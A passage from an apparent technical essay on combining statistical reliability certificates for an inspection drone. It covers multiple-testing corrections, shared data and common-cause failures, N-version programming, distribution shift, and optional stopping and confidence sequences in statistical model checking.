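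The developers also need to divide the budget if they can accept the drone in more than one way. Suppose the drone carries a camera and a laser scanner, and the developers will accept it if either of two proofs succeeds. Both proofs use the same 29 certificates, but the first takes the cable's position from the camera and the second from the scanner.

If the system claim is false, each proof relies on at least one bad component. If one of the 29 shared components is bad, neither proof can succeed unless that component passes its test, so the test can keep the full 1%. Otherwise the camera and the scanner must both be bad, and the developers accept the drone if either passes. The probability that at least one passes is at most the sum of the two error probabilities, so the camera and the scanner get 0.5% each, which requires 15% more trials in each of their tests.

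*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) arrives at a similar mixture for online experiments, in which a company tries a new version of a product on some of its users. The company divides the error probability among metrics if an improvement in any one is enough to approve the new version, but not among metrics that must all avoid worsening by more than a set margin. A retest after a repair gives the drone another chance of approval, so its developers also can no longer simply leave the error probability undivided once they allow repairs.

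Reusing individual certificates raises a similar problem. Suppose the drone project ends because some components failed their tests, and another team takes over the ones that passed. If each test used the whole confidence budget, the chance that the team inherits at least one false certificate can be as high as 30%, because a bad component that passes its test is now reused even if others fail.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that claims which stand alone need no correction, because running other tests does not make any single test less reliable. This is right for a team that chose its detector before seeing any results and relies on that certificate alone. The argument fails for a team that picks from the certificates that succeeded. A manufacturer that publishes 30 certificates should therefore divide the confidence budget among them, so that the 1% limit holds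 for any proof its customers later build from them.

### Holm's procedure

For tests of fixed claims, *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a well-known improvement on the Bonferroni division. Holm's method can accept more claims with the same limit on the probability of accepting any false one.

His method uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that a component exactly at its failure bound would do at least as well as the tested one did. For n failure-free trials, it is (1 − εᵢ)^n. A component passes a test with error probability δᵢ if its p-value is at most δᵢ. The Bonferroni division compares every p-value with δ/k. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/k, the second with δ/(k − 1), and so on up to δ for the last. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and certifies only the components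 before that point.

The union bound shows why this is valid. Suppose m of the k components are bad. The chance that any of them has a p-value of δ/m or less is at most m · δ/m = δ. Otherwise, every bad component has a p-value above δ/m. When the procedure reaches the first bad component, at most k − m good ones have come before it, so at least m components are left and the threshold is at most δ/m. The bad component's p-value is above that threshold, so the procedure stops without certifying it.

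The gain is largest when some claims are very easy to establish, because they use up the strictest thresholds. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten claims are false, four are obviously true and two are moderately hard to establish. The Bonferroni division accepts both moderately hard claims with probability 43.9%, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 56.5%.

This helps when each accepted claim is useful by itself. The drone's proof needs all 30 claims, and Holm's procedure certifies them all only if the sorted p-values stay below thresholds that rise from 1/3,000 to 1%. The intersection–union test requires only that the largest p-value is at most 1%, so it accepts every proof that Holm's procedure would accept and some that it would reject.

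The developers could plan different numbers of trials to match Holm's rising thresholds. The table compares this plan with the other two methods for the drone, using zero-failure tests with εᵢ = 1/30,000.

| | Error probability per certificate | Average number of trials per component | If one component fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1/3,000 | 240,000 | The other 29 certificates remain valid |
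| Holm | 1/3,000 to 1/100 | 213,000 | Components with fewer trials than the failed one also lose their certificates |
| Intersection–union | 1/100 | 138,000 | The developers reject the whole proof |

Hochberg's procedure, which the FDA also describes, uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. If that p-value is at most δ, the procedure accepts every claim, as the intersection–union test does. Otherwise, it can still accept some of them. However, its error guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about dependence, and can fail for some negatively correlated tests.

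Holm's procedure also doesn't help developers who estimate failure bounds and then add them. As Holm points out, it can't produce smaller confidence sets than the Bonferroni division, so the upper bounds would be no lower.

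## What changes when certificates share data or fail together?

Errors in validation can depend on one another, and so can failures in operation. If developers compute two certificates from the same recorded flights, an unusually easy set of flights can make both false, which affects the confidence budget. If fog blinds two cameras on the same mission, that affects the failure budget. Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. The same fog can blind two cameras even if their certificates come from separate data sets. A battery model and a cable detector tested on the same flights may never fail together.

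### Thirty certificates from one data set

All 30 certificates can use the same recordings. Sharing them does not change any certificate's δᵢ, and the union bound lets the developers add the δᵢ however the certificates depend on one another. The recorded missions must still be independent of one another, because each test needs independent trials.

With equal shares of the confidence budget, each certificate needs about 240,000 missions, so 30 separate data sets would contain 7.2 million. One shared set of 240,000 is enough if the developers finalized the components and the claims before seeing any results. However, the controller must be tested in real or simulated flights rather than on recordings, because its commands change where the drone goes next.

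Sharing data changes how the errors are distributed. A shared set that happens to contain too little fog can make many certificates false at once. In the extreme case, all 30 are false together with probability 1/3,000, and otherwise all are true. If the errors never coincide, exactly one certificate is false with probability 1%. The expected number of false certificates is 0.01 in both cases. The guarantee is less likely to depend on a false certificate when the errors coincide, but a drone with 30 false certificates may exceed its failure budget by much more than a drone with one.

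If the developers did collect 30 independent data sets, they could use slightly larger shares. With independent errors, the probability that all k certificates are true is at least (1 − δᵢ)^k. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the Šidák division, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák:

δᵢ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k).

For 30 certificates and δ = 0.01, each Šidák share is 3.350 in 10,000, compared with 3.333 in 10,000 under the Bonferroni division. A certificate with a failure bound of 1/30,000 then needs about 150 fewer trials out of 240,000. With δ = 0.01, the Šidák share is never more than about 0.5% larger than the Bonferroni share, however many certificates there are. This gain doesn't justify collecting 29 extra data sets.

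ScenicProver's rules multiply confidences on the assumption that all the evidence is independent. But Vin and colleagues note that each simulated run can provide evidence for every contract on the components, and results from shared runs are generally not independent.

The conflict is easy to remove. In the proof of the composition rule, independence serves only to show that both bounds are correct with probability at least c₁c₂. The union bound gives c₁ + c₂ − 1 without that assumption, and the difference is

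c₁c₂ − (c₁ + c₂ − 1) = (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = δ₁δ₂.

For two confidences of 99.9%, the tool would print 99.80% whether or not it assumed independence. The braking study probably satisfied that assumption anyway, because it combined simulated tests of the perception system with a figure for the brakes that was meant to come from outside testing.

### One certificate for several claims

When several certificates share data, developers can also replace them with one. In ScenicProver's drone study, the requirement consists of three guarantees, one about keeping a safe distance and one each about approaching the wall and the floor. If each had its own certificate at 99.9% confidence from the 1,752 baseline runs, combining the three would certify a success rate of only about 98.8%, at 99.7% confidence. The tool instead counts a run as a success only if all three guarantees hold, and applies the Clopper–Pearson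 formula once. This certifies a success rate of 99.61% for all three together, at 99.9% confidence.

The inspection drone could gain even more from this. Suppose 10 of its 30 components process images and can all run on the same recordings. Ten separate certificates need 240,000 recordings. A joint certificate can use the combined shares of all 10 components. It states, with an error probability of 1/300, that at most 1 mission in 3,000 has a failure in any of the 10, and it needs only about 17,000 failure-free recordings.

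The developers could even test all 30 components jointly. They would then need 4,603 failure-free missions to certify a failure bound of 1 in 1,000 with δ = 1%. But these would have to be missions of the complete drone, so the developers could count mission failures directly, and the proof would add almost nothing. Replacing any component would also make the test obsolete. A joint certificate makes more sense for components that run on the same data and change together.

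### One margin for a whole path

Conformal prediction offers a similar choice when a network predicts a pedestrian's position at each of the next T time steps. A planner needs an error margin for every step, and all the margins should hold at once with probability 1 − α.

Papers by Lindemann and others calibrate a separate margin for each step with a miss rate of α/T and combine the steps with the union bound. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use a single score for the whole path instead. If Rₜ is the prediction error at step t, the score is

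R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where the w's are positive weights. Conformal prediction gives a margin C that the score of the next path exceeds with probability at most α. If the largest weighted error is at most C, then so are all the others, so the error at step t is at most C/wₜ for every t. This removes the need for a union bound.

The weights are necessary because errors usually grow with time. With equal weights, the last step would nearly always determine the score, and the first step would get a needlessly wide margin. Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that add up to 1 and minimize the margin C on a separate set of paths. If they used the calibration paths instead, those paths would influence the score they calibrate, and the next path would no longer be equally likely to take any rank.

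Both methods were tested on simulated pedestrians, with T = 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and α = 5%. The table shows their measured coverage over 100 random splits of the data and the sample sizes calculated from the formulas.

| | Union bound over 20 steps | One maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for each calibrated score | 0.25% | 5% |
| Smallest possible calibration set | 399 paths | 19 paths |
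| Extra paths for the weights | none | 50 in the test |
| Measured coverage of whole paths | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| Paths for a certificate with ε = 5% and δ = 1% | 3,037 | 90 |

The union bound reaches 99.45% coverage, but it leaves the planner with much wider margins. With about 600 calibration paths, a miss rate of 0.25% sets the margin at each step to the largest error in the calibration set. The maximum-score method uses the 568th smallest of 596 scores, so a few extreme errors don't affect it. Cleaveland and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they predicted the altitude of a simulated fighter jet, and they suspect that extreme errors were less pronounced there.

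The last row of the table is for certificates that include the second number conformal prediction lacks. Their margin is the largest calibration score. If the developers use separate margins, they have to divide both ε and δ by 20, because they calculate all 20 margins from the data. If they use the maximum score, they don't have to divide either, but they still need the extra paths to choose the weights.

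A score based on the sum of the errors can also match the safety requirement more closely than their maximum does. The proof in the opening example requires the detector's error and the controller's error to be at most 1 metre each, but the drone stays 2 metres from the cable whenever the errors add up to at most 2 metres. An error of 1.4 metres in one is therefore harmless if the other is 0.3 metres. A certificate on the sum would count fewer missions as failures, but it needs flights on which both components run together.

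### Common causes

In operation, the effect of a common cause of failure depends on how the system combines its components. If the drone needs every component to work, a common cause makes the sum of the components' failure bounds too cautious but still valid.

For redundant components, the error goes the other way. Suppose the drone has two cameras and needs only one of them. Fog occurs on 1 mission in 100, and each camera fails on 10% of foggy missions and never otherwise. Each camera therefore fails on 1 mission in 1,000, and multiplying the two probabilities gives one joint failure in a million missions. But even if the cameras fail independently in fog, they fail together on 1 mission in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If the same patches of thick fog defeat both, they fail together on 1 mission in 1,000. Without information about dependence, a proof can bound the probability of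 joint failure only by the smaller of the two cameras' failure bounds.

A majority vote among three sensors can fail more often than one sensor alone. Let N be the number of sensors that fail on a mission. The vote can go wrong only if N is at least 2, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most E[N]/2. If each sensor fails on 1 mission in 1,000, the bound is 1.5 in 1,000. The vote can reach this bound if sensors fail only in pairs and each of the three pairs fails on 1 mission in 2,000. If the sensors failed independently, the vote would fail on about 3 missions in a million.

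The developers can still benefit from redundancy if they test the two cameras as one component, which fails only when both cameras fail. They then need recordings from both cameras on the same missions, because separate data sets can show how often each camera fails but not how often both fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurements of this kind of dependence come from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the outputs is supposed to correct any one version's mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

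Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

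At least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

Some pairs were much more dependent than others, a difference that can't be seen in the individual failure rates. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times, so the expected number of joint failures under independence is 0.3. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, although their programmers studied at different universities. A system that needed only one of the two to work would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence.

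Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if this angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places.

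They caution that the result covers only one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it is useless. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the idea looked promising. Redundancy works well against physical wear because worn parts generally fail independently, but it doesn't follow that redundancy works as well against design mistakes.

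Language models have greatly reduced the cost of N-version programming, which used to be a major obstacle. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with creating many versions from one specification. Lower costs do not make the versions fail independently, and programs from the same model might share more mistakes than programs from 27 students. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs might also share mistakes, so it is doubtful that their failure probabilities can be multiplied.

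### Inputs that the test never sampled

So far, each certificate has described its component correctly, and only the combination was in question. But a component may also face different inputs in the full system than in its own test. Suppose human pilots recorded the validation flights and approached a cable from below on only 1 mission in 10,000, while the drone's planner does so on 1 in 50. The detector fails on 1 in 10 of these approaches.

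In the test, they add only 1 in 100,000 to the detector's failure rate, which is compatible with a failure bound of 1 in 30,000. In operation, they cause a failure on 1 mission in 500, twice the drone's whole failure budget, even though the certificate is still true for the recorded flights.

If every kind of situation is at most r times as frequent in operation as in testing, the failure probability in operation is at most r times as high. A proof could include this factor, but someone would have to establish r, and the example's r of 200 would raise a certified failure rate of 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 150. It would usually be better to collect the validation data with the planner that the drone will use.

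ScenicProver's composition rule avoids the problem by requiring both bounds to refer to the same distribution of traces. Vin and colleagues define this distribution as depending on both the system and its surroundings, because the system's actions change what happens next. They list as an advantage that developers need to retest only the components that have changed. This is right for contracts with a Lean proof, which covers every possible trace. For a tested contract, it is right only if changes to other components leave the frequencies of situations roughly as they were, so a new planner can invalidate the certificate of an unchanged detector.

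Contracts with assumptions need particular care because their failure rates depend on how often the assumptions hold. A contract about behaviour in fog counts as satisfied on every clear run, because its assumption fails there. If 1 run in 1,000 is foggy, a component that always fails in fog has a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. If the drone moves to a coast where 1 mission in 10 is foggy, the failure rate rises to 1 in 10.

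### Two changes at once

Separate certificates may also fail to combine because each covers a different disturbance. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies AI agents that act on records from software tools, such as a risk score for a payment. A record may be slightly wrong when the agent uses it. Its label may name the wrong source, or the score may have drifted since the tool computed it.

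In the example, the record lists a score of 0.46 with a credit check as its source. The agent may approve the payment if the score is at most 0.60, but the limit is 0.52 if the score actually came from a sanctions screening. The score may also have drifted by up to 0.10.

If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below the credit check's limit of 0.60. If only the source is wrong, the score is 0.46, which is still below the limit of 0.52. The approval therefore looks safe when each error is checked separately. But if both are wrong, the true score may be 0.56 and the limit 0.52, and the payment should not go through. The same can happen for any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

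This mistake is in the logic and doesn't involve probabilities. "Safe if only the score changes" and "safe if only the source changes" do not together imply "safe if both change", so a proof checker would reject that step. The drone's developers could make the same mistake if they tested the detector in fog with a clean lens and in clear air with a dirty one, then concluded that it works in fog with a dirty lens.

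Delattre and colleagues solve the problem by checking the full range of scores for every source that the label could stand for. In the settings they measured, 3.5% to 12% of cases passed both separate checks but failed the joint one. One setting used French rules for social housing, where the income limit depends on the zone. A check of the recorded values alone approved all 1,773 such cases, and the joint check approved none. With the joint check, the system refers more decisions to people. It left 57% and 46% of decisions to the agent on two data sets with natural traffic. They state that they have not measured how often cases that fail only the joint check occur in deployed systems.

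Since the drone's developers only need a bound on the failure rate, they can also sample missions from actual operation, where fog and dirty lenses occur together at their real frequency. Or they can keep the two separate tests and count every mission with both fog and a dirty lens as a failure. If at most 1 mission in 100,000 has both, this uses 1% of the failure budget, but that frequency needs a certificate too.

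### Watching the assumptions in flight

A drone can also check during a mission whether the assumptions of its safety proof still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) describe a way to do this for systems with neural-network controllers in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first prove that the system is safe under assumptions about, for example, its starting position and sensor noise. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates from recent observations how likely the assumption is to hold. They combine these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. If this confidence drops, the system can switch to a backup controller or ask a person for help.

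The simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them. This presumes that the assumptions are independent, which Ruchkin and colleagues call conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. But the effect of a shared cause depends on whether safety needs all the assumptions or only one. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 90%. If safety needs both, the product is 81%. That is too cautious if a shared cause always violates both, since the true probability is then 90%, and slightly too high if the violations never coincide, since the true probability is then 80%. If safety needs only one, as with redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99%, but the true probability with the shared cause is only 90%.

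Ruchkin and colleagues also prove how reliable the product is for two assumptions that must both hold. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest errors of the two monitors, meaning the largest gaps between a monitor's stated confidence and the actual frequency with which its assumption holds. Under their independence conditions, when the product is x, both assumptions hold with probability at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂), as long as x is larger than both errors.

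With a product of 0.9 and errors of 0.05, this bound guarantees only 72%. Even with perfect monitors, it guarantees only 81%, because the proof uses only the fact that each monitor's confidence is at least as high as the product. Such a bound is far too weak for a failure budget of 1 in 1,000.

The method performed better than its guarantee in two simulated case studies, a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the two monitors' confidences differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 0.29 and 0.24 on average, and their product differed by 0.13. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors' confidences differed by 0.11 and 0.24, and their product by 0.11. But when Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence, the product overstated safety by about 0.18 in the worst group of each study. Squaring the product removed the overstatement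 for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car.

For the inspection drone, such a monitor would be most useful for triggering a landing when fog sets in. If landing is safe, the proof would only have to count the missions on which fog sets in and the monitor misses it. The developers would have to certify how often that happens using flights that run both the monitor and the detector, because fog that makes the detector fail may also make the monitor fail.

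## Can the verifier keep sampling until the proof goes through?

So far, the developers have fixed the number of trials in advance. When a test narrowly fails, they may be tempted to continue it. Suppose a detector needs a certificate with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. It can pass with no failures in 299 trials or with at most one in 473. A detector with a failure rate just above 1% passes each test on its own about 5% of the time. If the developers start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 when it fails, such a detector passes 7.6% of the time. A second extension, to 628 trials with at most two failures, raises this to 9.3%.

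Sampling involves optional stopping when its length depends on the results. Developers who test a single component can avoid this. But for a model with thousands of unknown probabilities, nobody knows beforehand how many samples the proof will need, so the usual verification algorithms sample until the result is precise enough.

### One interval for every transition

A Markov decision process models a system in which a controller chooses an action in each state, and the system then moves at random to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For the inspection drone, a state might combine its distance from the cable, the wind and the battery charge, and the actions might be to advance, hover or turn back. Engineers can often list the possible transitions but have to estimate their probabilities from data.

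The value of a state is the highest probability of eventually reaching a given set of states from it, under any strategy for choosing actions. If the set consists of the states in which the drone has hit a cable, the value is the crash probability under the worst possible choices, so an upper bound on the value also bounds the crash probability of every planner that chooses among these actions.

Statistical model checking estimates such values from sampled runs. The algorithm in Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger's *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) samples runs and counts how often each transition occurs. It uses the counts to infer an interval for each transition probability, then solves the resulting interval model to get a lower and an upper bound on the value. If the bounds are too far apart, it samples again and repeats the process.

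In their example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 1/2. The algorithm has sampled it five times, with one success and four dead ends. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48, so the probability of a dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the value is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05 and the bounds on the value are about 0.1 apart. In a larger model, the algorithm updates each state's bounds from those of its successors, using the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow.

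If the interval for each transition contains the true probability, the final bounds contain the true value. The result therefore depends on many certificates, one per transition. Because the bounds depend on the data, the exception for tests that must all pass doesn't apply, and the verifier has to divide δ among the certificates.

A proof can need hundreds of thousands of certificates. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes a wireless-network model with 254,964 state-action pairs and an average of 1.31 possible successors per pair, or about 334,000 transitions. If a verifier divides δ = 10% equally among the transitions and uses Hoeffding's inequality, each one needs about five times as many samples as it would if it had the whole 10%.

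### Transitions that need no confidence

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) looked for ways to get more from the same data. The usual practice at the time was to divide the confidence budget equally and use Hoeffding intervals.

One improvement is to replace Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of samples, but a sample average varies much less when the true probability is near 0 or 1, and Clopper–Pearson intervals take this into account. Even in their worst case, when the samples split evenly between the two outcomes, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average. The reduction is much larger for rare events. Certifying one of the drone's failure bounds of 1/30,000 with δᵢ = 1/3,000 would take 3.6 billion failure-free missions with Hoeffding's inequality and 240,000 with Clopper–Pearson.

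Meggendorfer and colleagues got almost the same average factor, 1.29, from the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, and used that interval for their combined results. But *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which the same three researchers co-wrote, lists it among the unsound methods. At high confidence levels, the interval too often fails to contain a true probability close to 0 or 1. A safety proof works in that range, so it should use Clopper–Pearson.

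The larger savings come from transitions that need no share of the confidence budget. If an action has only one possible successor, that successor has probability 1. If it has two, an interval for one probability also gives an interval for the other. This doesn't extend to three successors, because the estimate of the third probability would combine the errors of the other two.

Other transitions cannot affect the property. If some action in a state leads to the goal with certainty, the value of that state is 1, whatever its other actions do. If no path from a state leads to the goal, its value is 0. If a strategy can keep the system within a group of states indefinitely and eventually reach any of them from any other, all states in the group have the same value, so only the transitions that leave the group matter.

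The verifier can also estimate several steps at once. In one example, a region of the model contains more than ten unknown probabilities, but the system can leave it through only two actions. The verifier only needs to estimate where the system ends up under each action, which means estimating two numbers instead of more than ten. A joint certificate reduces the number of estimates in the same way for components that run on the same data.

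Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated the worst-case number of samples for models from a standard benchmark collection and a Mars rover. The improvements that don't depend on the goal reduced this number by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the verifier also used the goal to discard irrelevant transitions, the average factor was about 91, with a range from 1.6 to 1,579.

They then ran both versions on simulated data and measured how many samples the improved one needed to match the old one's precision. In six of nine cases, it needed less than a tenth as many. In the best case it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140, and in the worst cases about half as many. However, the old version's precision was sometimes very poor. In one case its bounds were 0.91 apart, which rules out almost none of the range from 0 to 1 that a probability can take.

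All of this assumes the set of possible transitions is known. If it isn't, the verifier needs a lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists. With a limit of 1/3, the chance of missing a particular successor in n samples is at most (2/3)^n, so six samples keep it below 10%. This is the zero-failure formula again, and the error probability counts against the confidence budget.

Without such a limit, no finite sample gives a guarantee over unlimited time. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has only shown tails. If heads has any positive probability, it is certain to appear eventually, and otherwise it never will, but we can't tell which is true from any finite series of tails. For the drone, someone would have to show by other means that, for example, no gust can push it from a given state into the cable.

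### The same δ in every round

These savings apply to a fixed set of samples, but the loop recalculates every interval from a larger sample in each round. Kueffner and colleagues list seven methods with this structure and find that six of them use the full δ again in every round. The correctness proofs of these six are therefore invalid. Two of the six papers share an author with the critique.

The flawed proofs conclude that errors in earlier rounds don't matter because each round is correct with probability at least 1 − δ and the algorithm reports only the last one. But the data determine which round is last, so the argument would work only if the rounds at which the algorithm stops were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

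Kueffner and colleagues use a model with four states. From the start state, the system moves to a middle state with probability p and to a dead end with probability 1 − p. The middle state always leads to the goal, so the value of the start state is exactly p.

Suppose p is 1/2 and the verifier calculates a Hoeffding interval after every sample. After n samples, the margin on each side of the sample average is

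√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest deviations of a sample average that keep recurring, however long the sampling continues. For p = 1/2, their size is

√(ln ln n / (2n)).

The number ln(2/δ) is fixed, while ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly. With probability 1, the sample average will therefore eventually lie further from p than the margin allows, and the interval will miss p. The same argument works for Clopper–Pearson and any other interval that contains the sample average and shrinks like 1/√n. Each interval is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, but the probability that all of them are correct is 0.

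This certainty applies only in the very long run. The law's curve overtakes Hoeffding's margin at n = e^(2/δ), which is about 485 million samples for δ = 10% and a number with 87 digits for δ = 1%. But the interval can also miss earlier, and every further look at the data adds another chance of a miss.

A miss does harm only if the verifier stops there. In this simple form of the example it wouldn't, because the stopping point is fixed in advance. The width of a Hoeffding interval depends on n and not on the results, unless the interval reaches 0 or 1.

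Kueffner and colleagues therefore add a second unknown. Suppose the verifier doesn't know that the middle state always leads to the goal, and has so few samples of that step that its interval still runs from 0 to 1. It bounds the value by multiplying the two intervals, which gives a range from 0 to U, where U is its upper limit for p. If the user asks for a range narrower than p, the verifier stops when U falls below p, which is exactly when the range no longer contains the true value, p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U will eventually fall below p, so the final answer is wrong with probability 1.

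The example is artificial because it requires a strange sampling plan and a requested width exactly equal to p. If the requested width is slightly smaller, the verifier may run forever, but its answer is wrong whenever it stops.

### Flawed proofs and wrong results

The tools may still have given correct answers despite the flawed proof. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing implementations with Hoeffding intervals reliably fail, which they attribute to Hoeffding's inequality being extremely conservative. For p = 1/2 and δ = 10%, a sample average lies outside Hoeffding's margin only about 1.4% of the time, so the verifier can check the result several times before the total error probability exceeds 10%.

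The evidence is stronger for Clopper–Pearson intervals. These are narrower when the sample average is closer to 0 or 1, so a verifier that stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough tends to stop when the average happens to be extreme. The statistician Jesse Frey showed that, for some settings, the final interval misses the true value more often than δ allows. Budde and colleagues later found the same problem when they calculated how often such intervals contain the true value, using a confidence level of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points.

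It is therefore risky to adopt the improved intervals without also repairing the loop. A verifier that reuses δ with Hoeffding intervals may be protected because those intervals are wider than necessary. Switching to Clopper–Pearson to save samples removes much of that protection.

Some common confidence intervals are unsound even if the verifier checks them only once. The width of the textbook Wald interval depends on the observed variation, so after 50 trials without a failure the interval is the single value 0. A component that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 trials. A verifier that checks the width after every trial and stops once the interval is narrow enough will stop after the first trial, because one result shows no variation. Budde and colleagues report that many statistical model checkers use methods of this kind, based on the central limit theorem.

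For a single probability, the verifier can avoid the problem by calculating the number of samples beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points at 90% confidence, whatever the true probability. Budde and colleagues also describe two-step plans, which use part of δ for a rough estimate that determines how many more samples are needed. Frey instead lowers the error probability of each look just enough to keep the total at δ, but this becomes very hard to calculate beyond a few hundred samples.

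### A share of δ for every look

A more general repair uses the union bound a third time, now over the looks at the data. Before sampling, the verifier fixes a list of sample counts n₁, n₂, n₃, … at which it will calculate intervals. It assigns look i an error probability δᵢ so that these probabilities sum to at most δ, even if the list is infinite. All the intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the verifier can stop at any look. It can also use the intersection of all the intervals calculated so far.

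Ashok and colleagues divide δ among the rounds, giving δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second, δ/8 to the third and so on. This makes theirs the only sound method among the seven. Their published code had a bug in this division, so Kueffner and colleagues wrote a corrected version for their experiments.

Halving the share each time uses up the budget very quickly. An alternative is to make the shares proportional to 1/i². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, look i then gets

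δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²).

At look 100, this leaves about 1/16,000 of δ, while repeated halving leaves less than 1 part in 10^30.

If the verifier looks after every b samples, so that nᵢ = bi, halving has a worse defect, because the intervals never shrink to a point. The margin is proportional to the square root of ln(1/δᵢ)/nᵢ. With halving, ln(1/δᵢ) is i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ), which grows linearly with i, as nᵢ does. The ratio therefore approaches ln 2/b instead of 0. With Hoeffding's inequality and 100 samples between looks, the margin never falls below 5.9 percentage points.

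Ashok and colleagues' experiments used halving with 10,000 simulations in every round. The margin for a transition that the system tries once per simulation then cannot fall below 0.59 percentage points, however many rounds are run. Their intervals are still valid, and their convergence theorem uses a different schedule, which they call infeasibly long.

The drone's developers could run into the same limit. Suppose they test a component in batches of 10,000 missions, check the results after each batch, and give each check half of what remains of the component's δᵢ of 1/3,000. Even if the component never fails, they can never certify a failure rate below about 1 in 14,400, which is short of the target of 1 in 30,000. If the k-th check instead gets a share proportional to 1/k², they reach the target after 490,000 failure-free missions, about twice as many as a test with a single check needs.

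They could do much better with fewer looks. They could look first after about 255,000 missions, then after two, four and eight times that number. If no failure occurs, this takes only 6% more missions than the original 240,000. But if the proof doesn't go through at the first look, they can't look again until they have doubled the sample.

### Bets that remain valid at every moment

The union bound ignores the overlap between looks, where each new sample includes the old one. A confidence sequence uses this overlap. It is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the sampling continues. Equivalently, the interval at the stopping time is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever rule the verifier uses to decide when to stop. If the probability that some interval missed the true value were greater than δ, a verifier that stopped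 at the first miss would be wrong with probability greater than δ.

One way to construct such a sequence is through betting. Suppose someone claims that a component fails with probability q, and a sceptic bets against this with a starting capital of 1. Before each trial, the sceptic predicts a failure probability u. If the component fails, the capital is multiplied by u/q. If it works, the capital is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If the claim is true, the average factor is

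q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect to gain or lose. A process of this kind, which starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays level on average, is a test martingale.

If the claim is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the sceptic stops betting once the capital reaches 1/δ. The average capital is still at most 1 at any later time. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were above δ, these cases alone would bring the average above 1. The result extends Markov's inequality to cover all times at once. The verifier can therefore check the capital after every trial and reject q when the capital reaches 1/δ.

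The drone's developers can use such a bet to test a component against the failure bound of 1/30,000. The sceptic always predicts u = 1/300,000, a tenth of the bound. Each successful mission multiplies the capital by about 1.00003, and each failure divides it by 10. If the component's failure rate is above the bound, the average factor is below 1, so the capital reaches 3,000 with probability at most 1/3,000.

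Without failures, this takes about 267,000 missions, and each failure adds about 77,000. A component with a true failure rate of 1 in 300,000 missions eventually passes with probability 1, after about 359,000 missions on average. The same component passes the zero-failure test with 240,000 missions only 45% of the time. The developers must keep the component unchanged throughout and choose each prediction before they see the mission's result.

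The zero-failure test is a bet of this kind with u = 0. Its capital grows a little faster and reaches 3,000 after 240,000 missions, but a single failure reduces it to zero.

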